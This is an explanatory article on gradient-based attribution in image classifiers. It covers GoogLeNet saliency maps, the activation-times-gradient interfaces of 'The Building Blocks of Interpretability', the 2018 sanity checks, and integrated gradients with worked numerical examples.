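# Gradient-based attribution in the Building Blocks of Interpretability and the sanity checks for saliency maps

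## Image classifiers, activations, gradients and saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image, marking the parts that mattered most to a neural network's output. Researchers use these maps to check what a network relies on. If a classifier labels a photograph "junco", a small bird, and the map highlights the bird's head and wing, the network seems to have used the right evidence. But a map that looks right may not carry any information about the network that produced it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that traces sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. For some methods the two looked strikingly alike, so a viewer with only the pictures could mistake the edge detector's output for an explanation.

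By then, heatmaps of this kind were already part of larger tools. A few months earlier, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) had presented interactive displays that apply the same kind of calculation to a network's internal layers. To follow either work, a reader needs to know how an image classifier computes its answer and what a gradient measures.

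### How a convolutional network classifies an image

The displays use GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). They designed it for that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value (150,528 numbers in total), and returns a score for each class. It has 22 layers, counting only those with weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

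Most of the layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds small filters, each a grid of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the layer's input, multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and then does the same at the next position. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a diagonal edge responds to it anywhere in the picture. A filter applied at every position is called a channel, and the number it outputs at one position is an activation.

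A layer's activations therefore form a three-dimensional block, with two axes for image position and one for channels. GoogLeNet's first convolution yields a block of 112 by 112 positions and 64 channels. Deeper layers have coarser grids and more channels. The layer that Szegedy and colleagues list as "inception 4d", and which the Distill article calls "mixed4d", has only 14 by 14 positions but 528 channels, or 103,488 activations per image. The 528 channels are the stacked outputs of filters of three sizes and a pooling branch, which run side by side. A column through the block holds the responses of all 528 detectors at one position, and a sheet holds one detector's responses across the whole image.

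Each convolution is followed by a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Every few layers, max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window of a channel. GoogLeNet uses 3 by 3 windows and moves them two positions at a time, which halves the grid's height and width.

GoogLeNet averages each of its last 1,024 channels over the remaining 7 by 7 positions, then forms 1,000 weighted sums of these averages, called logits, one per class. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. A class can therefore gain probability without gaining any evidence. If two classes have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73%. If the second logit falls to 0, the first class's probability rises to about 88%, although its own logit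 has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits for this reason when generating images to represent a class.

### The gradient and the first saliency maps

The gradient of a logit is the list of rates at which it changes as each input changes. A function with two inputs shows the idea:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If x₁ increases by a small amount, f increases by w₁ times that amount, and the same holds for x₂ and w₂. The gradient is therefore the pair (w₁, w₂). Adebayo and colleagues use the gradient of this function as their simplest example of an explanation that depends on the model, because changing the weights changes the gradient by the same amount.

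A deep network has no such pair of weights to read off, but a computer can obtain the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time from the logit back to the pixels. A convolution multiplies the gradient by its filter's weights. A ReLU passes it back unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, and blocks it if the input was negative. A max-pooling window sends all of it to the position that held the largest activation. For a given image, each ReLU either passes or blocks the gradient, and each pooling window selects one position. A network made only of these layers behaves like a linear function of the pixels, as long as changes to the pixels are too small to alter which ReLUs pass the gradient or which positions the windows select.

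Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman built their saliency map on this approximation. Near a given image I₀ they wrote the score of class *c* as

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b,

where w is the derivative of S_c with respect to the image, taken at I₀. In a linear model, they reasoned, the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is, so the size of the derivative should do the same job here. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour. The map shows the largest of the three in absolute value, so that a pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.5. One backward pass yields the whole map. The paper credits a similar technique to earlier work by Baehrens and co-authors, published in 2010.

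The 2013 paper also gave some evidence that saliency maps locate objects. Its method took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background's, ran a standard colour-segmentation algorithm using both samples, and drew a box around the largest connected region. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network had been trained only on class labels, without boxes. It also beat the same team's fully supervised entry from the year before, which had an error rate of 50.0%. The result is respectable for such a simple method, but it is weaker evidence that the maps explain the classification, because the segmentation step also used the photograph's colours to find the object, and because a map may highlight the object without showing which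 of its features affected the score.

*SmoothGrad* (2017), which proposed averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image, described raw gradient maps as visually noisy and, at best, a rough match for the regions a person would pick. Taking the absolute value also removes the gradient's sign, so the map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues left the 2013 method out of their comparison for this reason in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

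### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if the input changed slightly. People who look at a heatmap often want to know each part's contribution instead, meaning how much of the image's score that part accounts for. Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

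C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more to the predicted capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put 20,000 euros into the first and 500 into the second, the first yields 21,000 and the second 5,000. About four fifths of the predicted capital then comes from the investment to which the prediction is less sensitive. The sensitivities help the investor decide where to put the next euro, while the contributions show where the 26,000 came from.

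A contribution also needs a baseline, a reference point to count from, which in the example is no investment at all. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts these terms and argues that researchers should compare the two kinds separately because they measure different things. The labels are unfortunate, because other authors call any explanation of a single prediction "local".

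With images, it is easy to overlook the difference between what would change a classifier's score and what produced it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) examines a version of the gradient map that squares each derivative. The squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the score varies with small changes to the image, and not to the score. In the paper's example of a car detector, such a map shows what would make the picture more or less of a car, whereas the user probably wanted to know what makes it a car.

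*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives an example of this with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The network classifies the picture correctly, but the gradient map highlights the flowers, which are not evidence of a rooster. The paper suggests that changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and so, "most probably", raise the score. That explanation is a conjecture about one image, but the same problem appears in a case that needs no conjecture. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) applied plain gradients to a regression problem with three linear effects and one quadratic effect. The gradients gave each linear input a relevance close to one at every value, so they could not show how much an input had added to a particular prediction. They also fail to show this for a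 quadratic term such as x², which adds 9 to the output at both x = 3 and x = −3 but has a gradient of 6 at x = 3 and −6 at x = −3.

The usual way to turn sensitivity into contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input. Montavon and colleagues show that these products add up exactly to the score if the network is piecewise linear and scaling the input by any positive factor scales the output by the same factor, as in a ReLU network without bias terms. They describe an input as relevant under this method if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it.

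Multiplying by the input, however, makes the map depend on the picture as well as on the network. For the function f above, the sensitivity map contains only the weights, while the contribution map contains w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. A pixel with the value zero therefore has a contribution of zero, however strongly the network would respond to a change in it. How much a map should change when the weights change also differs between the two kinds, and much of the later argument over the 2018 tests stems from this difference.

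### Feature visualization and the two works of 2018

A heatmap over hidden channels would mean little to a viewer who did not know what the channels detect. Feature visualization produces a picture for each one. In the procedure described in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the researcher starts from random noise, computes the gradient of a chosen channel's activation with respect to the image, changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly, so practitioners constrain it, for instance by penalising fine detail or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step. In GoogLeNet, the pictures progress over successive layers from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. Some units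 do not have one clear meaning. For example, a unit in the layer mixed4e responds to cats' faces, foxes and the bodies of cars. Feature visualization shows what a unit responds to in general, but not whether the unit affected the classification of a given photograph. Attribution addresses that question by dividing an output score among inputs or hidden units.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines feature visualization with attribution. Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Katherine Ye and Alexander Mordvintsev published it in the online journal Distill on 6 March 2018. In Google's announcement of the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) gave the example of a network that detects a floppy ear, which raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Feature visualization produces the picture of the ear, and attribution, which the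 article computes as activation times gradient, links the ear to the breed.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* followed in October 2018 and appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its authors were Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer, Michael Muelly, Ian Goodfellow, Moritz Hardt and Been Kim, most of them at Google Brain, the research group where Olah also worked. They compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks that had random weights or had learned from shuffled labels.

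The two works share people as well as an employer. Gilmer, who co-wrote the later tests, was acting editor for the Distill article. One of the article's three reviewers, Qiqi Yan, had written *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) with Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly. That paper introduced integrated gradients, a method that Adebayo and colleagues later tested. Adebayo and Kim also co-wrote *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, a 2017 critique that the Distill article cites. The doubts about saliency maps therefore came from people close to those who were building on attribution. However, Adebayo and colleagues mostly tested maps over pixels, while the Distill interfaces assign credit to positions and channels inside the network.

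## Activation times gradient and the interfaces built on it

To assign credit to positions and channels inside GoogLeNet, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses one calculation in all its interfaces. It estimates a hidden unit's effect on an output as the unit's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. For a unit with activation aᵢ, and the logit S_c of a class *c*, the attribution is

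Aᵢ = aᵢ × ∂S_c/∂aᵢ

If a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 4, and the "Labrador retriever" logit rises by 0.5 for every 1 added to that activation, the detector's attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A negative derivative makes the attribution negative, so the unit counts as evidence against the class. One backward pass, stopped at the chosen layer, gives the derivatives for all 103,488 units of mixed4d. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" describes the method as fairly simple and predicts that essentially any other attribution method could replace it in the interfaces.

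The rule also applies to combinations of units. Let v be a pattern of activations over the layer, such as all the activations at one position, and let g be the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer. The attribution of the pattern is the dot product v·g, which multiplies each entry of v by the matching entry of g and adds the products. If a pattern has two parts, its attribution is the sum of the parts' attributions. All the displays rely on this property, and they differ mainly in which products they add.

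### A first-order approximation

Like the first saliency maps, the formula treats the network as linear around its actual state. If the layer's activations change from a to some nearby a′, the logit becomes approximately

S_c(a′) ≈ S_c(a) + Σᵢ gᵢ(a′ᵢ − aᵢ)

Suppose a′ is the same as a except that unit *i* is at zero. Only one term of the sum remains, and the logit falls by about aᵢgᵢ, the unit's attribution. The attribution therefore estimates the effect on the logit of switching off that unit alone. If a′ has every unit at zero, the estimated fall is the sum of all the attributions. Both estimates use zero activation as the baseline.

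The approximation is good for small changes, but switching off a strongly active unit is a large change. Ancona and colleagues show that when one input goes to zero and the others stay fixed, the score falls by exactly the input's value times the average of the score's derivative with respect to that input between zero and that value. The same holds for a hidden unit. Activation times gradient uses the derivative at the actual activation instead of the average, so it is exact whenever the derivative is constant between that activation and zero. It takes far less computation than measuring each unit's true effect, which for mixed4d would require more than 100,000 runs through the rest of the network for a single image.

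Activation times gradient is exact at GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer, mixed5b. After that layer, the network only averages each channel over 49 positions and computes the logits as weighted sums of those averages. A unit with activation a, in a channel whose weight for the class is w, therefore adds exactly wa/49 to the logit, which equals its activation times its gradient. The attributions add up to the logit minus its constant bias term. Between mixed4d and the logits there are more convolutions, ReLUs and a max-pooling layer, so the gradient can change as a unit's activation falls.

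Individual attributions can be wrong even when they sum to the output. For example, f(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) outputs 1 at a = 2 and b = 1. The derivatives there are 1 and −1, so the attributions are 2 and −1, which sum to 1. But setting a to 0 lowers the output by only 1, not the 2 given by its attribution. The ReLU stops the output from going below zero, and the derivative at a = 2 doesn't reflect that limit.

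At the input layer, where the "activations" are pixel values, the same formula is known as gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues trace it to linear models, where practitioners routinely inspect the product of each coefficient and its feature's value. Ancona and colleagues credit the version for deep networks to Shrikumar and co-authors, who proposed it in 2016 to make attribution maps sharper. Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the added sharpness comes from the photograph itself. They also prove that, in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, gradient times input gives the same result as one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the units at each step.

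In a hidden layer, activation times gradient multiplies the gradient by the strength of detected features rather than by pixel values. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a nonzero attribution always has the same sign as the gradient, and a unit that does not fire gets an attribution of zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation also makes the attribution independent of how a channel is scaled. Suppose someone doubles the weights and bias of one channel's filter and halves the weights that later layers apply to that channel. The network computes the same function as before, but the channel's activations are twice as large and its derivatives half as large. A ranking of channels by activation alone or by gradient alone would change, but the product of the two stays the same.

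### Saturation and products

An output can stop responding to the very unit that produced it. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable and one ReLU:

f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

The function f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a) rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 because the ReLU outputs 0. At a = 2 the derivative is 0, so activation times gradient gives an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0, even though a is the function's only input and has raised f from 0 to 1. At a = 0.5 the method gives the correct attribution, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A detector's attribution can therefore drop to zero when the detector fires more strongly.

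Because of this effect, called saturation, a unit with zero attribution may have no influence on the class, or it may supply more evidence than the network needs. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the derivative over a path from the baseline.

Switching the unit off would reveal the mistake in this example, because f would drop to 0. This test can fail when two units are redundant. Let f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) at a = b = 1. Both derivatives are 0, and switching off either unit leaves f at 1 because the other is sufficient. The output drops to 0 only when both are off. Comparing attributions with the removal of single units is therefore a useful check, but it can miss the same contributions that the gradient misses.

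A product of two activations causes the opposite error. For f(a, b) = ab at a = b = 1, the derivative with respect to a is b and the derivative with respect to b is a, so both are 1. Each unit gets an attribution of 1, for a total of 2, although f is only 1. Each attribution is correct on its own, since setting either unit to zero lowers f from 1 to 0, but together they don't correctly divide the output because they count the same 1 twice. With three units multiplied together, the total would be 3.

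Image classifiers can have the same problem, even though convolutions, ReLUs and pooling layers never multiply one activation by another. For units that are either on or off, a ReLU with a negative bias can give the same output as a product. For example, a dog's-head detector that needs both a snout and an ear might compute ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of the snout and ear units. It outputs 1 when both parts are present and 0 when either is missing. Its derivatives at (1, 1) are both 1, so the snout and the ear each get an attribution of 1, and the total is again 2.

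### The semantic dictionary

The interfaces build on what *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls a semantic dictionary, which shows viewers what the numbered channels detect. It pairs each activation with a feature visualization of its unit and sorts the pairs by activation size.

Lucid, the software library behind the article, includes notebooks of runnable code, one of which builds such a dictionary for mixed4d. The viewer moves a pointer over the photograph to pick one of the 14 by 14 positions. The four most active of the 528 channels at that position appear beside the photograph, each with an icon and a bar whose height is proportional to its activation. The icons come from a large sheet with one picture per channel, which takes a few hours of GPU time to make. Each channel keeps the same icon at every position and for every photograph, so only the bar heights and the choice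 of channels change.

The article uses pictures rather than verbal labels because labels lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to, and labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences.

The dictionary shows what the network detected at a position but contains no attribution, so a channel can come first in the list even if the "Labrador retriever" logit does not respond to it. A weakly active channel with a large derivative may matter more but not appear in the top four. The icons also work best where each channel has one clear meaning. Lucid's notebook describes GoogLeNet as unusual in this respect, for reasons Lucid's developers did not know, and suggests using groups of units for networks in which concepts are more entangled.

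### Adding up by position or by channel

In mixed4d, each class has one attribution per unit, far too many to look at. Spatial attribution adds up the products over all the channels at one position:

A(x, y) = Σₖ a(x, y, k) × g(x, y, k)

This leaves 196 numbers per class, which the user sees as a saliency map. Each cell stands for what a hidden layer detected in one part of the image, whereas an ordinary saliency map marks pixels. Grad-CAM, a related method, averages each channel's gradient over the positions before multiplying by the activations.

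The article's display computes the attribution from every position to all 1,000 classes and uses dimensionality reduction to condense the result into one overlay. When the user points at a cell, a legend lists the classes that the position supports most. Ordinary backpropagation would need a separate pass for each class. Lucid's code for *Activation Atlas*, another project built on the library, avoids this by pushing the activation vector at one position forward through the linearized network, which gives that position's attribution to every class at once.

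The overlay sits on top of an activation grid. Each cell contains a picture of what the channels there jointly represent, and cells with stronger activations are larger. Lucid's *Activation Grids* notebook shows how to make these pictures by running feature visualization on each position's whole activation vector. According to the notebook, the grid can look incoherent when the pictures are optimized independently, with some dog snouts facing left and others right. Its improved version lets positions with similar activations share part of their picture. This makes the grid easier to read, but some of the visual agreement between cells comes from how the code draws them.

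Channel attribution adds up the same products in the other direction, over all positions of one channel:

A(k) = Σₓ,ᵧ a(x, y, k) × g(x, y, k)

For mixed4d this gives 528 numbers. The user sees icons of the channels that contributed most to a class, such as a floppy-ear detector that supported "Labrador retriever". Pointing at an icon brings up a heatmap of that channel's activations over the photograph, along with the classes the channel supports most.

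Each sum discards what the other keeps, and positive and negative terms can cancel in both. A made-up layer with two positions and two channels shows how much can disappear:

| | Ear channel | Whisker channel | Sum by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left position** | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Right position** | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Sum by channel** | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The spatial map of this layer is blank, although every unit in the layer affects the logit. The channel view shows that the ear channel raised the logit overall and the whisker channel lowered it, but it understates both effects at the left position and hides their reversal at the right. The heatmap over the photograph does not restore this information, because it shows where a channel fired, not where its firing raised the logit. The ear channel fires at both positions but lowers the logit at the right one.

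### Groups found by matrix factorization

Showing every unit separately would avoid these losses but overwhelm the viewer. The article's compromise is to look for groups of units that tend to fire together in the image at hand. It first flattens the activation block into a table with one row per position and one column per channel, which for mixed4d means 196 rows and 528 columns. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates this table as a product of two much smaller ones:

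activations (196 × 528) ≈ positions (196 × 6) × channels (6 × 528)

All entries must be zero or positive. With six groups, each group has a map of how strongly it is present at every position and a list of how much of each channel it contains. Multiplying a group's map by its list gives a full block of activations, which is the part of the layer's activity that the group accounts for. The two tables together hold 4,344 numbers, about 4% as many as the original block.

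The attribution of a group is then the dot product of the group's part of the activations with the gradient. For each group, the user sees an icon, made by feature visualization of the group's combination of channels, and a map laid over the photograph. The display therefore combines the "what" of a channel with the "where" of a position. According to the article, the groups seem more independent and more meaningful when the factorization has to stay non-negative, although they then reproduce the activations less efficiently. The article gives no measurements to support this impression, which comes from use.

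Grouping also loses information. Each group combines channels in the same proportions at every position, so if an ear and a muzzle fall into one group, it cannot represent a place where only the ear matters. Positive and negative contributions can still cancel within a group. The groups together only approximate the layer, and the activity they leave out gets no attribution in the display.

The groups leave out different information depending on the goal of the factorization. Here the goal is to reproduce the activations, and the usual algorithms minimize the squared error, so strong activations dominate. A weak activation with a large derivative may have an important effect on the class and still be absent from all six groups. The Building Blocks of Interpretability also discusses factorizing the gradient, for users who want to know what would change the network's behaviour, or the attributions,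 for users who want to know what caused it. Attributions can be negative, so the non-negative method would need some change to work on them.

The groups are also specific to one image. Each new image needs its own factorization, so the third group in one image need not correspond to the third group in another.

### Attribution between hidden layers

The output in the formula can be any single number whose gradient can be computed, not only a class score. If bⱼ is the activation of a unit in a later layer, aᵢ × ∂bⱼ/∂aᵢ estimates how much unit *i* of the earlier layer contributed to it. The output can also be a sum over many units, such as one channel's activations at all positions.

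In the article's spatial display, pointing at a position in one layer shades the other layers according to attribution. In the channel display, clicking on a channel shows which lower-layer channels contributed most to it and which higher-layer channels it supports most. A user might follow an ear detector up to a dog's-head detector and then to "Labrador retriever".

By the chain rule, a unit's gradient is a sum over every path from the unit to the logit. The ear detector may contribute strongly to the dog's-head detector and also to other detectors that count against Labradors, so its attribution to the Labrador class could be small or even negative. The connections between detectors also hold for only one photograph, because another image switches different ReLUs on and off, which changes the derivatives between the same two channels.

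Groups pose an additional problem because factorizing each layer separately gives groups that need not correspond across layers. The article makes them compatible by splitting each activation in the earlier layer among the later layer's groups, in proportion to the size of its attribution to each, and factorizing the enlarged table. Attribution then helps determine the groups as well as describe them, so any error in it affects the groups themselves. The authors were not confident that this was the best method and expected later work to replace it.

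### Two changes to the gradient for spatial maps

For spatial attribution, the article does not use GoogLeNet's true gradient. Max pooling makes that gradient noisy because each pooling window passes the whole gradient to the position with the largest activation. Suppose a window contains activations of 5.0 and 4.9 and zeros elsewhere, and the derivative arriving from above is 1. The first position gets an attribution of 5.0 and the second gets zero, but a slightly different photograph could reverse the result. The attribution of 5.0 also overstates the effect of removing the first activation. If that activation went to zero, the pooled value would fall by only 0.1, to 4.9.

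The first change shares the gradient among the positions in a window in proportion to their activations. In the example, the derivatives become about 0.51 and 0.49, and the attributions about 2.5 and 2.4. An implementation posted on the PyTorch forum, in *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, does this by replacing the maximum with a smoother quantity, the average squared activation divided by the average absolute activation. The derivative of that ratio is only roughly proportional to the activations. For a window with activations of 5 and 1, it is about 0.94 and −0.39, so the weaker position gets a negative share. Proportional sharing would give 0.83 and 0.17.

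The second change cancels a checkerboard pattern that sharing alone would not remove. Neighbouring pooling windows in GoogLeNet overlap by one position, so positions along each axis alternate between lying in one window and lying in two. A position on the grid can therefore receive gradient from one, two or four windows. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes the article's remedy as Gaussian blurring, which averages each value with its neighbours.

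There is good evidence that this noise comes from the architecture. In *Saliency strikes back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023), the high-frequency content of the gradient in a ResNet50, another image classifier, jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy of the network behaved similarly, and average pooling reduced the pattern. The researchers also used the pixel gradient to predict the network's response to small changes in the image, and filtering out the high frequencies barely worsened the predictions. This supports treating the fine pattern as noise, at least for small changes.

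However, a smoothed gradient is no longer the gradient of the network that classified the photograph. Herdt and colleagues raise this problem for a similar repair to convolutions that move two positions at a time. If researchers change only the backward pass, they no longer know whether they are explaining the original model. The paper tests this by also changing the forward pass, so that the smoothed gradient is the new network's ordinary gradient. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15% to 73.00% for a ResNet50 and from 73.29% to 53.25% for the smaller ResNet34, so the ResNet34's smoothed gradient belonged to a much worse classifier. A trained replacement for the strided convolutions kept the ResNet34's accuracy at 73.12% and still gave smoother maps. These results show that a smoother map can describe a different network, but the figures do not carry over directly to GoogLeNet, where the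 repair concerns max pooling and only one layer of strided pooling separates mixed4d from the logits.

### A dog and a cat in six groups

One Lucid notebook applies group attribution to a photograph of a dog and a cat. It factorizes the activations of mixed4d into six groups and sorts them left to right by the column where each group's map peaks. It then computes each group's attribution to the logits for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". The notebook uses the ordinary gradient here, without the changes for max pooling. The last row of the table shows each group's attribution to "Labrador retriever" minus its attribution to "tiger cat".

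| Group, left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labrador retriever** | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| **Tiger cat** | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| **Difference** | 4.25 | 4.07 | 0.78 | 0.04 | −1.71 | −2.89 |

Groups 1 and 2, on the left, count strongly towards the Labrador and slightly against the cat. Groups 5 and 6, on the right, do the reverse. This pattern is expected, since the dog is on the left of the picture and the cat is on the right.

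Groups 3 and 4 show why it is useful to compute attributions for both classes. Group 4 has a modest attribution of 0.71 to the Labrador, but it supports the cat almost equally, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. Group 3 lowers both logits, but it lowers the cat's by more, so it favours the Labrador over the cat.

The difference row is the attribution to the gap between the logits, which the softmax turns into a ratio of probabilities. If the linear approximation held all the way to zero, removing group 6 would multiply the Labrador's probability relative to the cat's by about 18 (*e* to the power of 2.89). The notebook never removes a group and reruns the network, so it is unknown whether the approximation holds that far. The real effect could be larger if group 6 is saturated, or smaller if another group supplies the same evidence.

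The totals are even harder to interpret. The attributions add up to 4.37 for "Labrador retriever" and −0.17 for "tiger cat", but the negative total doesn't show that the network found no evidence of a cat. Each total leaves out the activity that the six groups don't reproduce and the score that the network would give with the whole layer set to zero. The totals also have no obvious scale. The notebook computes nothing for the other 998 classes, and a class with a total near zero could still outrank most of them. The notebook doesn't print the logits either, so there is no way to tell how much of either score the groups account for.

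The number of groups is also a choice. With five or eight, the factorization would divide the same activity differently, and a group with a small attribution might split into two with large, opposite ones. The attributions can still be tested. According to the table, subtracting group 2 from the activations should lower the "Labrador retriever" logit by about 3.76 and raise the "tiger cat" logit by about 0.31. A single run through the remaining layers would check both predictions.

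## Path attribution and the choice of path

Activation times gradient fails on a saturated unit because it uses the derivative at only one point, the layer's actual state. Path attribution uses derivatives along a path from the baseline to that state. At each small step, it multiplies each unit's derivative by the change in that unit, and the unit's attribution is the sum of these products. The method works for pixels as well as hidden units.

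Let F be the output, a′ the baseline and a the actual point. A path γ(t) starts at γ(0) = a′ and ends at γ(1) = a. Unit *i* then has the attribution

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which the path changes unit *i*. Mathematicians call this a line integral. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses the straight path, on which all units move from their baseline values to their actual values in proportion. Each unit's rate of change is then constant and can move outside the integral:

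Aᵢ = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(a′ + t(a − a′)) dt

The integral is now just the average of the derivative along the line. A computer approximates it with *m* evenly spaced points:

Aᵢ ≈ (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂aᵢ(a′ + (k/m)(a − a′)), for k = 1 to m

With a baseline of zero and m = 1, this is activation times gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. Each point requires one backward pass.

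The same researchers describe a case of saturation in a blog post, *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*. GoogLeNet assigned a probability of 0.999961 to the correct class for a photograph of a fireboat, but gradient times input added up to only 0.000046. When they gradually brightened the photograph from black, the probability levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness. Gradients at the actual image therefore did not capture the earlier rise in probability, and they highlighted pixels below a bridge instead of the boat.

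Much of this shortfall comes from the softmax, because a probability that close to 1 can hardly rise further. Using log-odds removes this effect. The log-odds are the logarithm of the fireboat's probability divided by the combined probability of all other classes. Measured this way, gradient times input adds up to about 1.2, while the true change from the black image is more than 10. The linear estimate is still far too small, but by a factor of nine or more instead of 20,000. The Distill interfaces use logits, so they avoid the softmax part of the problem.

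### Completeness

Path attributions always add up to the change in the output. To prove this, follow the output along the path. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

d/dt F(γ(t)) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂aᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t)

Now integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. The right side becomes the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes the value at the end minus the value at the start, so

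Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(a) − F(a′)

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the path, so completeness holds for curved paths too. Completeness gives users a simple check on the computation. For f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a) at a = 2, five points give an attribution of 0.8, but the output has risen by 1. Five points are too few; 101 points give 0.99. The check covers only the total, so a method that assigned the whole change to one arbitrary unit would also pass.

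ReLUs and max pooling complicate the proof because their derivatives jump. The 2017 paper required only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0. Their repaired proof also requires a limit on the function's steepness, which ReLU networks satisfy, and a path on which F is differentiable at almost every point. A network can violate this last condition. For max(a, b) at a = b = 1, the straight path from zero runs along the line a = b, where neither partial derivative exists. Software still returns numbers there, but which unit gets the credit depends on how the software breaks ties.

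### Path-dependence

Integrated gradients gives the right answer for the saturated function f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a). As a rises from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average derivative is ½, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, whereas activation times gradient gave 0.

For the product f(a, b) = ab at a = b = 1, both units equal t along the straight path. The derivative with respect to a is b, so a receives the integral of t from 0 to 1, which is ½. By the same calculation, b also receives ½. The total is 1, which matches the output, whereas the linear method counted the output twice and gave a total of 2.

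The straight path is only one of many. Suppose a rises to 1 first, while b stays at 0. The derivative with respect to a is then 0 throughout, so a receives no attribution. When b rises afterwards, the derivative with respect to b is 1, so b receives the whole output. If b rises first, a receives the whole output instead. The attribution is path-dependent because the division among units changes with the path, even though every path gives the same total.

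The table adds two functions from the discussion of the linear method. Each cell gives the attribution of a, then that of b.

| Function and point | Linear | Straight path | a rises first | b rises first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ab at (1, 1)** | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) at (1, 1)** | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **ReLU(a − b) at (2, 1)** | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |

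When the output needs both units, as in the product, the unit that rises last gets the credit. When either unit is enough, as in the second row, the unit that rises first gets it. The straight path splits the credit evenly in both cases, so the attributions alone are not enough to tell whether the output needs both units or either one.

In the last row, the straight path gives the same result as the linear method because of how the network responds to scaling. In a network made of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling, without bias terms, shrinking all the inputs by the same factor doesn't change which signals pass through, so the gradient is constant along a straight line from zero. GoogLeNet's layers between mixed4d and the logits are of these kinds but have biases, so only the biases can make integrated gradients from zero activations differ from activation times gradient at mixed4d. Another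 path can change the attributions even without biases, as the last column of the table shows.

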